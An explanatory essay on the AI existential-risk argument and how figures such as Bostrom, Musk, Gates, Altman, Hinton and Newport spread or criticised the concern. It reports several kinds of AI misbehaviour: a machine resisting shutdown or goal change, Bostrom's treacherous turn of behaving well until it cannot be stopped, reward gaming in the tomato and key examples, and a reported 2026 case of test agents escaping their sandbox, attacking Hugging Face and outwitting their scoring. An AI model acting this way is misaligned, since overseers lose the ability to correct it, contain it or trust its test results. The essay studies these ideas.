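# How public figures came to fear advanced AI, and how books, podcasts and popular media spread the concern

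## The argument, and what counts as being persuaded by it

For most of the twentieth century, the idea that machines might take control from people was confined to science fiction and a handful of mathematicians. I. J. Good, a British mathematician and codebreaker, wrote in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and so leave human intelligence far behind. In the mid-2010s, The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines* listed Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk among the worried. By September 2026 the subject had become general news, and Scribner (2026) was explaining it to ordinary Axios readers in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

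These people use a few terms repeatedly. Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future, so a future in which everyone survives under the permanent control of machines would count. A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe.

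### The argument in four steps

The argument starts from the claim that AI systems may come to exceed human ability, including at the research that produces better AI systems. It doesn't require the systems to be conscious or malicious. A decade ago most researchers thought such systems too remote to discuss. Daniela Rus, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, said in The Week's article that the subject "rarely comes up", and her colleagues liked to compare the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

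Researchers now expect advanced AI sooner than they did a decade ago. In 2016, AI Impacts, a group that polls people who publish AI papers, asked them when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Their answer was 2061, and by the end of 2024 it was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The wording of the question matters a great deal, because researchers in the same survey said 2098 when asked when every occupation could be automated. The dispute now is largely about how fast AI will advance and whether AI that improves AI would set off runaway progress. Programs can already rewrite their own code in ways that make them better at rewriting it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) accepts this but denies that it demonstrates a self-sustaining acceleration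 of general intelligence.

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that high intelligence does not guarantee wisdom in a machine. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which he thought could serve more or less any goal, even counting grains of sand or making paper clips. He called this the orthogonality thesis, picturing intelligence and goals as two axes along which minds can vary freely. An obvious objection from moral philosophy is that a mind that understood enough might see what is right and feel bound by it. Bostrom replied that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty moral insight requires. The reply works, but it only shows that such a machine is possible. People actually disagree about which goals a real system, trained on an enormous amount of human writing, is likely to end up with.

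An odd goal is dangerous because most goals give a machine reasons to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put it as "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", a line that *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) borrows. Bostrom added that a machine has the same kind of reason to keep its goals from being changed, because with new goals it will not pursue the old ones. He called the general claim instrumental convergence.

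Some philosophers dispute this step in particular. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help with a great many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it. He points out that money would serve many of his own aims, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. The catastrophic conclusion also requires that machines would pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses its own, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not establish this.

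Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the step. He considers an agent that always picks the plan with the best expected result, and represents ignorance about its goals by drawing them at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Such an agent would often be more likely than not to choose power, because an option that leaves open everything its rival does, and more, cannot be worse for any goal. But when each option makes possible some outcomes that the other rules out, it may be impossible to tell which gives more power without knowing the agent's goals. In those cases, the principle that agents tend to seek power predicts nothing. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which are the agents people worry about.

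This would matter little if developers could reliably choose a machine's goals, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee them. Training rewards what developers can measure, which can differ from what they want. Thorstad himself describes the standard cases. One program, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Negative feedback may not correct such behavior. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* raises the possibility that it would reward a system for seeking power discreetly, or where nobody is watching.

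Thorstad answers that many of these examples depend on very simple systems. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine itself a superintelligence ordered to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for the right moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a system can describe good conduct and still depart from it during a long task. In July 2026, a month after the date on Thorstad's paper, agents in an OpenAI hacking test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Outside investigators found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to outwit it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report. This resembles the tomato program's fault,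 but on a far larger scale and in complex systems. It strengthens the claim about alignment much more than the claim about power, because the agents were not seeking lasting power over anybody.

To reach catastrophe one must add that the machines succeed, and that their success ruins people's future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote the whole chain out as six premises, which Thorstad reproduces:

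1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful, goal-directed AI systems.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems seek power over humans.
5. The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

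Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. In an invented example, a person who gives every premise 95% should give the conclusion 74%. At 80% each, the conclusion falls to 26%, even though every step seems likely to that person. At 60% each, it is under 5%. A person can therefore be persuaded by part of the argument without being persuaded by all of it. Tarsney defends a version of one premise and is unsure how much weight he gives the argument as a whole. A celebrity who calls AI "dangerous" may have accepted even less of it.

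### What a p(doom) figure answers

People rarely estimate p(doom) by multiplying the probabilities of the argument's steps. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating it, and that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, from which survivors might recover.

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who once ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, gave several estimates of AI risk, any of which a journalist could report as his p(doom). He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. For a takeover by systems that humans themselves had built, he said 15%, or about 50% if nobody tried to avoid it. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future by any route in the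 same ten years.

The estimates vary further with the date and the assumed pace of AI progress. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts in May and June 2026 estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median ranged from 0.08% by 2030, if AI progress is slow, to 10% by 2100, if it is rapid, a 125-fold difference for the same panel and the same type of catastrophe.

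The same number can also refer to different events. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. The researchers' median in the 2024 AI Impacts survey was also 10%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) quotes the survey's question.

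| Who | Figure | What would happen | By when | Stated assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, in the Los Angeles Times | over 10% | human extinction | within a decade | none |
| Median AI researcher, in Portfolio | 10% | extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | no date in the question | none |
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | 10% | an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity | 2100 | rapid AI progress by 2030 |

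Kauk also put the survey question to 241 language models. Their result was also 10%, and he suspects that they were partly repeating published polls from their training data. People's answers also shift with small changes in phrasing. In an earlier round of the AI Impacts survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

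Some people object to putting any probability on AI doom. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning on both sides, includes the objection that a valid probability requires past occurrences and a known mechanism, and that AI doom has neither. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, partly agrees. "Nobody knows how to estimate it," he told the BBC, though he called 10% within a decade a not unreasonable estimate, according to a collection of experts' remarks in International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The objection counts against treating 10% and 15% as meaningfully different. It has less force when people use a number loosely to show whether they think the danger is negligible or pressing, as long as they specify the event and the date.

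### Evidence that someone changed their mind

An exposure is a documented encounter with the argument, such as reading a book, hosting a guest or watching a video. Showing that an exposure changed a person's mind requires four pieces of evidence: a record of what they thought earlier, the date of the exposure, a record of what they thought later, and their own explanation of the change. If the earlier record is missing, the person may already have had the worry without mentioning it. If the date is missing, the worry may have come before the exposure. The person's explanation is fallible, since people often remember events as neater than they were, but without it we know only the order of events.

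The earlier and later views must also be about the same question. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He may be more alarmed than he was in 2023, but several of his figures from that year covered a period starting when powerful AI arrives, whenever that is, while the later remark is about how soon from now the risk could come. He could have changed his mind about when the danger will arrive without changing his mind about how large it is.

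Other things can change a person's mind in the same months as a book. The most obvious is seeing AI improve or misbehave. SMARTmania reported that the debate grew louder in July 2026 after the Hugging Face attack, which could make people uneasy without any new argument. Colleagues matter too. In April 2014 the physicist Max Tegmark invited 33 people to his house to talk about existential threats from technology. They founded the Future of Life Institute, and Tegmark then persuaded a number of well-known people to lend their names, so some of them heard the argument along with a request from a friend.

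Commercial interest may lead a company to advertise the power of its product by calling it dangerous, or to play the danger down to avoid regulation. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, in a series of video interviews with laboratory researchers, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Money cannot fully explain the warnings, though, because many of those who signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk were independent of industry, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out.

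Audience demand also shapes coverage. Hawking, Tegmark and two co-authors wrote in 2014 that AI was potentially the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, but CNBC's headline mentioned only the worst. A host who sees that warnings draw viewers has a reason to repeat them, whatever the host believes. Self-selection makes persuasion harder to identify too, because somebody who buys a book about the dangers of AI may already be somewhat worried.

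In an invented case, a television presenter named Ruth Pell tells a newspaper in May that warnings about AI are science fiction. In August she posts that she has just finished a book on superintelligence, and in November she tells her viewers that AI could slip out of human control. This record allows a biographer to write that she became concerned after reading the book, but not that she became concerned because of it. She has never said what changed her mind, and there are other possible explanations. In September her brother, an engineer, showed her a program that did her research team's weekly work in an afternoon, and in October an interview about rogue AI was her most-watched segment of the year. If she had named the book and a claim in it that she used to disbelieve, the biographer would have some support for writing "because".

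### Chronology, 2014 to 2026

- **April 2014:** Tegmark's guests decide to form the Future of Life Institute.
- **2014:** Hawking and his co-authors publish their warning; Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **2015:** Musk gives $10 million for research on keeping AI under control.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **May 2023:** Hinton leaves Google and warns of the dangers; the Center for AI Safety publishes its statement.
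- **September 2025:** Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a test.
- **Early September 2026:** Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning, and Hubinger gives his figure of over 10%.
- **12 September 2026:** Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, calls for a slower pace of development; Sam Altman of OpenAI agrees.
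- **Autumn 2026:** Palisade Research, a non-profit, releases video interviews with 12 current and former laboratory staff.

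## How Bostrom's Superintelligence reached technology leaders

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, had developed parts of the argument in academic papers for more than a decade before Oxford University Press published his book *Superintelligence* in July 2014. The book went further and described how a machine might take over. A machine that improves itself could become so much more capable than every rival that nobody could stop it. While it was weak, it might behave well to avoid being switched off, then stop behaving well once its makers could no longer switch it off. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. If he is right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good behaviour later. He spent several chapters on ways to keep control, by limiting what the machine can do or by shaping its goals, and found weaknesses in all the obvious ones.

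*Superintelligence* sold far better than dense books usually do. Thornhill (2016), in *Artificial intelligence*, a profile of Bostrom for the Financial Times, reported that it had climbed into the New York Times bestseller list. In person, Bostrom didn't much resemble the prophet of doom described in the press. He told Thornhill it would be "a tragedy" if nobody ever developed superintelligence, asked for his life-extension pill "right away", and thought it too early for governments to regulate. His most famous reader repeated his warnings about the danger but not these other views.

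### What the famous readers wrote

On 3 August 2014, a month before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* went on sale in the United States, Elon Musk tweeted that it was "worth reading" and added, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reprinted a second tweet from the same day: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed.

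In October Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". That month he also asked governments to start regulating AI. HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" beside what was possible, he said, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*

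On 28 January 2015, a Reddit user asked Bill Gates how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," he replied. He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which he thought should be good if people managed it well, and to become intelligent enough to worry about a few decades later. He agreed with Musk and did not "understand why some people are not concerned". He didn't mention Bostrom, but two months later, at the Boao Forum in China, he recommended *Superintelligence*.

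In February 2015 Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, which funds and coaches start-ups, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other threats were more certain to happen but much less likely to kill everyone. He recommended Bostrom's book and agreed with him that a machine need not be evil to wipe people out. In a second post, in March, he asked governments to regulate the field. Musk's *Complaint* (2024), which opened his first lawsuit against OpenAI, quotes the February post to show that Altman had "purported to share" Musk's fears.

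Journalists usually listed Stephen Hawking with these men, but nothing ties his concern to the book. His article with Tegmark came out on 1 May 2014, two months before *Superintelligence*. It named Bostrom's institute among the few places studying the danger, so Hawking had probably heard of its work, at least from his co-authors. In December he told the BBC that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race", the sentence newspapers kept repeating.

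### Whether the book changed their minds

The four pieces of evidence needed to show a change of mind look like this for the three most quoted names.

| | Musk | Gates | Hawking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier view | Uneasy by June 2014 | No clear record | Warning in public by May 2014 |
| Exposure to the book | By 3 August 2014 | By March 2015, perhaps earlier | None on record |
| Later view | "Summoning the demon", October 2014 | "In the camp that is concerned", January 2015 | "The end of the human race", December 2014 |
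| Own explanation | A talk with Demis Hassabis in 2012 | In 2023, named the book among three that shaped his thinking | None |

Musk was worried about AI before the book came out. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he had invested in Vicarious, an AI start-up, to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence" rather than to make a return. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) repeated the quotation.

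Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, traces Musk's worry to Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who visited Musk's rocket factory in 2012. Over lunch, Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war or an asteroid strike. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats. Musk sat silent for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way to monitor it. Musk's lawyers told the same story in a court complaint and added that after the conversation he "became increasingly concerned". The two accounts are not fully independent, because the complaint quotes a line about Musk's dinner discussions that also appears in Isaacson's article, published five months earlier. But Isaacson also interviewed Hassabis, so Musk was not his only source for the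 visit.

When Musk testified against OpenAI in 2026, he said he had asked Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page thought this would be fine so long as the AI survived. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'," he told the court, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. This is compatible with the Hassabis story, because it explains why Musk wanted his own laboratory but not where his fear came from. Isaacson places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013, while the New York Times has placed it at his party in 2015. If the later date is right, the quarrel came after Bostrom's book and isn't evidence of what Musk thought before it.

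Bostrom's book may have sharpened Musk's fear of advanced AI, but it did not cause it. The book did give him the word "superintelligence". He recommended it to other people, along with *Our Final Invention*, a 2013 book on the same danger by the documentary maker James Barrat.

The evidence that the book had an influence is stronger for Gates. In March 2023 he wrote that three books had shaped his thinking about AI, including *Superintelligence*. The other two, by Tegmark and the computer designer Jeff Hawkins, came out after 2015 and so can't explain his Reddit answer. But "shaped" is a weaker word than "changed", and there is no record of when he read *Superintelligence* or what he thought before. It is reasonable to say that Bostrom influenced him, but it would be a guess to say that Bostrom alarmed him.

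Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* offers another explanation, that Gates, Hawking and Musk "were responding to an initiative" by Tegmark. The magazine gives no evidence for this. The explanation fits Hawking fairly well, since he wrote with Tegmark and advised the Future of Life Institute. It can't explain how Musk's concern began if the 2012 conversation happened as he and Hassabis remember it, and no document connects Gates to Tegmark before the Reddit answer.

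Personal contact therefore did more than the book to make Musk, and probably Hawking, worry about advanced AI, although both influences drew on the same small group of thinkers. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, had written his 2008 doctoral thesis on *Machine Super Intelligence*.

### Two retellings, by Tim Urban and Sam Harris

Most people who came across Bostrom's argument in those years learned it secondhand. In January 2015 Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, published two very long essays on superintelligence, illustrated with his own stick figures. Musk recommended them on Twitter.

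Urban kept the idea that intelligence and goals are separate and turned it into a story about a start-up that builds Turry, a machine that practises handwriting a friendly note to customers. Turry keeps improving, persuades its makers to connect it to the internet for an hour, and some weeks later kills every human so that nothing can interrupt its note-writing. The story includes the treacherous turn and the drive for resources, but readers can follow it without knowing either term.

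Urban relied much more than Bostrom did on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's claim that technological progress keeps accelerating, which makes superintelligence feel close and nearly certain. Bostrom was more guarded about dates, telling Thornhill that researchers might break through suddenly or get stuck for years. Urban also built his essays around Bostrom's idea that a species could end up permanently in one of two states, extinction or something like immortality. He gave little room to futures in which AI turns out to be useful, disruptive and survivable. He also left out most of Bostrom's chapters on methods of control, so a reader could finish the essays frightened and with little idea of what anyone was trying to do about the danger.

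Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and podcast host, condensed the argument into a 14-minute TED talk in June 2016. He asked his audience to grant that intelligence is a matter of processing information, that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are nowhere near the upper limit of intelligence. From these premises he concluded that people will eventually build something far more intelligent than themselves. He also argued that because electronic circuits run about a million times faster than the brain's, a machine no smarter than a team of researchers could do 20,000 years of their work in a week.

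The talk was effective because each of its three premises is easy to accept, but they only establish that such machines will come. To argue that the machines would be dangerous, Harris noted that people don't hate ants, yet destroy an anthill without a thought when it stands where they want to build. The comparison illustrates how a machine could kill people through indifference, but it gives no reason to expect the machine's goals to conflict with ours, a question Bostrom had spent much of his book on. A viewer could be convinced by the talk without hearing the step in the argument that philosophers dispute most.

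### What the fear led to

In early January 2015, Tegmark's institute gathered AI researchers, Bostrom and Musk at a private conference in Puerto Rico. The open letter that followed was milder than the headlines about it. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" while avoiding "potential pitfalls", and contained no mention of extinction. Thousands of people signed it, including researchers who thought Musk's warnings overblown, so a signature is not evidence that the signer feared the end of humanity. The letter is easy to confuse with the institute's July 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, which had about 2,500 co-signers by Scientific American's count.

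Musk gave the institute $10 million later that January. Hundreds of applicants asked for a share, and in July the institute announced 37 grants. The largest gave Bostrom, whose book Musk had read, $1.5 million for a new research centre.

Musk was also trying to keep advanced AI away from Google. According to Isaacson, Musk tried to outbid the company for DeepMind and made his last appeal to Hassabis over Skype from a closet at a party. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 and set up a safety council with Musk as a member. The council met once, and Musk thought it worthless. He warned President Obama in May 2015 and concluded that Obama understood the danger but would not act on it.

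He then turned to Altman. At a small dinner in Palo Alto, the guests discussed whether the world would be safer with a few AI systems under corporate control or with many independent ones. They decided that many would be safer, because competing systems could check one another. That December they announced OpenAI as a non-profit that would share its work.

Bostrom told Thornhill in 2016 that he liked OpenAI's non-profit status but worried about its openness, since less scrupulous developers could take published research and hurry ahead without safeguards. OpenAI, the most consequential result of the fear, was therefore built on a principle that Bostrom distrusted. The founders' motives were mixed from the start. In his complaint, Musk calls AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with human-like ability across a wide range of tasks) an especially acute danger in Google's hands. In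 the same paragraph, he complains that Google was already hard to compete with in its core businesses and that AGI would make competing nearly impossible.

### The researchers who objected

Days after Gates's Reddit answer, Popular Science published the views of several people who built AI systems. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called Musk's comparison with nuclear weapons "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted". He also distinguished intelligence from autonomy, since a program can be very good at a task without having any purposes of its own. On this view, people who assume that an intelligent machine would take charge are thinking of human beings, who have both intelligence and autonomy.

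Bostrom's answer was instrumental convergence, which doesn't require AI systems to want power for its own sake. But it applies only to systems that pursue goals over time and act on the world, and in 2015 hardly any did. LeCun's distinction was a good reason for calm about the programs of that time, but it is a weaker one now that companies sell AI agents for their ability to act on their own.

The magazine also questioned Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who later changed his mind, and the founders of Vicarious. One of the researchers said that building a machine as intelligent as a mouse in the near future would baffle them. Musk had claimed that the leading AI companies recognised the danger and were taking "great steps to ensure safety". Popular Science asked Vicarious, a company he had invested in to monitor the danger, about this claim and concluded that it was doing nothing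 about superintelligence.

LeCun, Bengio and both founders of Vicarious had nevertheless signed the January letter. They agreed with Musk that the problem should be studied but disagreed about how urgent it was. An Oxford academic who had worked with Bostrom told Thornhill anonymously that runaway superintelligence would not be among his top ten threats to humanity and was "a second half of the 21st century problem".

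The argument that superintelligence is too far off to worry about depends on forecasts, and the forecasts were poor. When Bostrom's book came out, experts expected that a machine would need another decade to beat the best human player at the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in March 2016. This early success does not show that superintelligence is near, but it does show that experts' predictions about timing were unreliable in either direction.

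### "Doom trolling"

Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reported that at the 2026 trial of his suit against OpenAI, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers remarked that "despite these risks" he was building a company "in the exact same space". Musk testified that he had long had "extreme concerns" about AI. He also admitted that he didn't know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them, according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*. Altman had to defend turning a charity into a business. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) concluded from the testimony that anyone running an AI company would struggle to present themselves as morally better than their rivals.

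Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, turned this unease into an argument in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, an essay the New York Times published in June 2026. He uses "doom trolling" to mean solemnly describing the harm your product will do while acting helpless to prevent it. His main example is a report in which Anthropic warned that AI might soon design its own successors and that people might lose control of it. Anthropic wrote that slowing down would be right "if it were possible". Newport reads the report to mean that the company will keep going for as long as less cautious rivals do.

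Newport then offers two explanations and condemns both. If the companies believe what they say, they think their products could wreck the economy or wipe out the species, and he writes that every reasonable ethical system would require them to stop at once and spend everything they have on making the others stop. If they don't believe it, they are frightening people for some other reason, such as making their technology look powerful before going public, attracting engineers, or winning regulation that smaller competitors can't afford to obey. In that case they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" for the benefit of a few shareholders.

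Newport compares AI companies with Ford. If Ford announced that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it could do nothing because trucks were too important to slow down, nobody would admire its candour. Newport wants AI companies to behave like any other manufacturer by saying what the product is for, justifying its costs and taking responsibility for the harm it does. If they won't, he wants customers to laugh at them, courts to hold them liable and the government to require safety testing before release. Compulsory testing would call the bluff of any company that boasts of its product's destructive power.

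He also answers the familiar argument that China would build the technology anyway. He says that geopolitics is the job of governments, and that a rival's possible wrongdoing doesn't give anyone the right to do the same wrong first. When American biotechnology companies worried about genetic engineering in the 1990s, they lobbied for limits instead of rushing to clone people before China could.

Newport's chief evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic refused to release publicly in April 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June the company released a version with safeguards. Newport asks why it could not have added them in April, and told PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026) that he did not consider Mythos a revolutionary leap over earlier models. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* traces the pattern back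 to 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous. OpenAI released it later, and the only result was more curiosity about the company. Yet the same column calls the evidence about Mythos "unsettling". Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic raised a false alarm, staged a publicity stunt, or fixed a real danger in two months.

Newport is less cynical than his essay suggests. He told PBS that he did not know which motive mattered most, but that Silicon Valley culture explained more than any commercial calculation. He said people there have talked about machines replacing humanity for so long that they no longer notice how it sounds to everyone else. He added that a campaign which "terrified the whole country" hardly looked like a clever plan. If he is right about the culture, most of the fear is sincere, and his complaint is about how people who sincerely hold it ought to act.

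He leaned further that way in September. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his former colleague Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that the company did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe. Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, treated this as a confession. The statement would be odd as marketing, but an honest warning can still be good for business. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the extinction warnings also advertise the technology's power.

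### The replies

The fears predate the companies, so it is very unlikely that the companies invented them to sell chatbots. Altman published his post ten months before OpenAI existed, when he had no AI model to sell, and Musk was already uneasy when his stakes in AI were small. This history tells us much less about how the companies use the fears now. People who were sincerely afraid at first can keep voicing the fear out of habit once they find that it attracts investors and recruits. A noble purpose was useful to OpenAI from its first day, because it was competing with Google's salaries to hire people.

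Hiding the danger is also the more common way to protect a dangerous business. A reader who replied to Newport's summary of the essay, *Dear AI Companies*, pointed out that oil companies in the 1970s knew their product carried grave risks and worked hard to hide them. Newport's Ford example can also be used against his argument, since we would think worse of Ford if it knew about the fires and kept quiet.

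The most important reply is that abstaining would leave the field to less careful people. Musk told the court in 2026 that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent". Altman had made the argument more plainly in a May 2015 email to Musk, which became public through the litigation. He wrote that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. Newport's two options don't include a leader who believes in the danger and, for this reason, builds AI anyway, without cynicism.

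Whether he is right depends on how his entry affects the other companies. Suppose, hypothetically, that he puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if only careless companies build superintelligence, and at 15% if his own careful company competes with them. He should then compete, however frightened he is. But if his entry makes the others hurry and raises the chance to 25%, he should stay out. The record since 2015 gives him some reason to worry about the second outcome. Fear of Google led to the creation of OpenAI, and Musk's anger at OpenAI helped to produce xAI, so each attempt at a safer alternative added another competitor. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, testifying for Musk at $5,000 an hour, told the court that this winner-take-all struggle was itself a threat to humanity.

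### What would tell sincerity from marketing

The trial did not settle the matter. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the judge had told the lawyers that AI's safety risks were not on trial. The case was still useful because lawsuits make private messages public. Altman's 2015 email is better evidence of his sincerity than any of his speeches, since he was writing to one man who already agreed with him that AI was dangerous. Internal documents that planned a frightening announcement for its effect on investors would be equally strong evidence of insincerity.

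During their feud in 2023, Altman called Musk "a jerk" and then said, "I think he does really care." This is also some evidence that Musk's concern was sincere, because Altman had good reason to say the opposite.

Another test is what a company gives up, though the results are hard to interpret. Anthropic gave up sales when it held Mythos back, but, as Newport notes, it also gained a reputation for caution. In June the Trump administration put the company's new models on an export-control list, which forced it to cut off access for a time. That was a real loss, but nobody supposes Anthropic planned it. A clearer sign would be a company stopping work it could have profitably continued, for a reason outsiders could check, and getting no publicity for it. Similarly, support for regulation is much stronger evidence when the rules fall hardest on the company asking for them than when they mainly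 burden smaller competitors.

Newport also suggests looking at timing. He told PBS that executives spent months predicting the end of white-collar work, then softened the message in the spring of 2026, around the time that Anthropic and OpenAI began talking to bankers about going public. Researchers could check this by comparing the dates of executives' statements with the dates of financial events. Even if the dates matched closely, the executives may have changed their message because they learned that they had been wrong about jobs, as Altman said he had.

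Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, wrote in September that at AI companies "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." This claim is easier to test. If the warnings are mostly marketing, senior employees should sound more worried in public than they do anonymously. An anonymous survey of laboratory staff, sorted by rank, would show whether senior employees are less worried than they sound in public.

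## Researchers and commentators who changed their minds after ChatGPT

Most of the researchers who dismissed Musk's and Gates's warnings in 2015 thought human-level machines were too far off for Bostrom's argument to matter yet, but didn't claim to have found a mistake in it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Within months, several people who had known the argument for years said publicly that they now took it seriously.

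### Hinton and Bengio move the date

Geoffrey Hinton had worked since the 1970s on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He said he had left so he could speak freely about the danger, and that Google had behaved responsibly.

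Hinton had accepted much of the argument long before. The New Yorker's 2015 profile of Bostrom described him and Hinton talking at the Royal Society in London. Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070, but he already thought that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He told Bostrom that he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". By 2023, the main change in his view was that he expected human-level AI sooner.

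Hinton gave two reasons for bringing it forward. Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which he had treated as a sign of real understanding. He had also been trying to make computers learn more like brains, on cheap, low-power hardware, and had come to think that the digital approach was better. He explained why in a lecture at Cambridge in May 2023. Bengio retells the argument in his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*.

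A person's knowledge is stored in the connections of one brain, and nobody can copy those connections into another. People have to pass knowledge on through language, and speech carries only about 39 bits a second. A digital network can run as thousands of identical copies. Each copy trains on different material, computes how its connections should change, and sends the changes to the others, so every copy gains what any of them has learned. Suppose a network has a trillion connections and records the strength of each in 16 bits. Transmitting those numbers at the speed of speech would take about 13,000 years, while a data centre could copy them in minutes. This comparison exaggerates the machine's advantage because many of the numbers are redundant, but the gap would still be enormous after any plausible correction.

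This supports the first step of the case for existential risk, that AI systems may exceed human ability. It is not evidence about which goals they would pursue or whether people could control them. Engineers had trained networks on many processors at once for years before 2023, so the sharing was not new, but it was surprising how much a network trained that way could learn.

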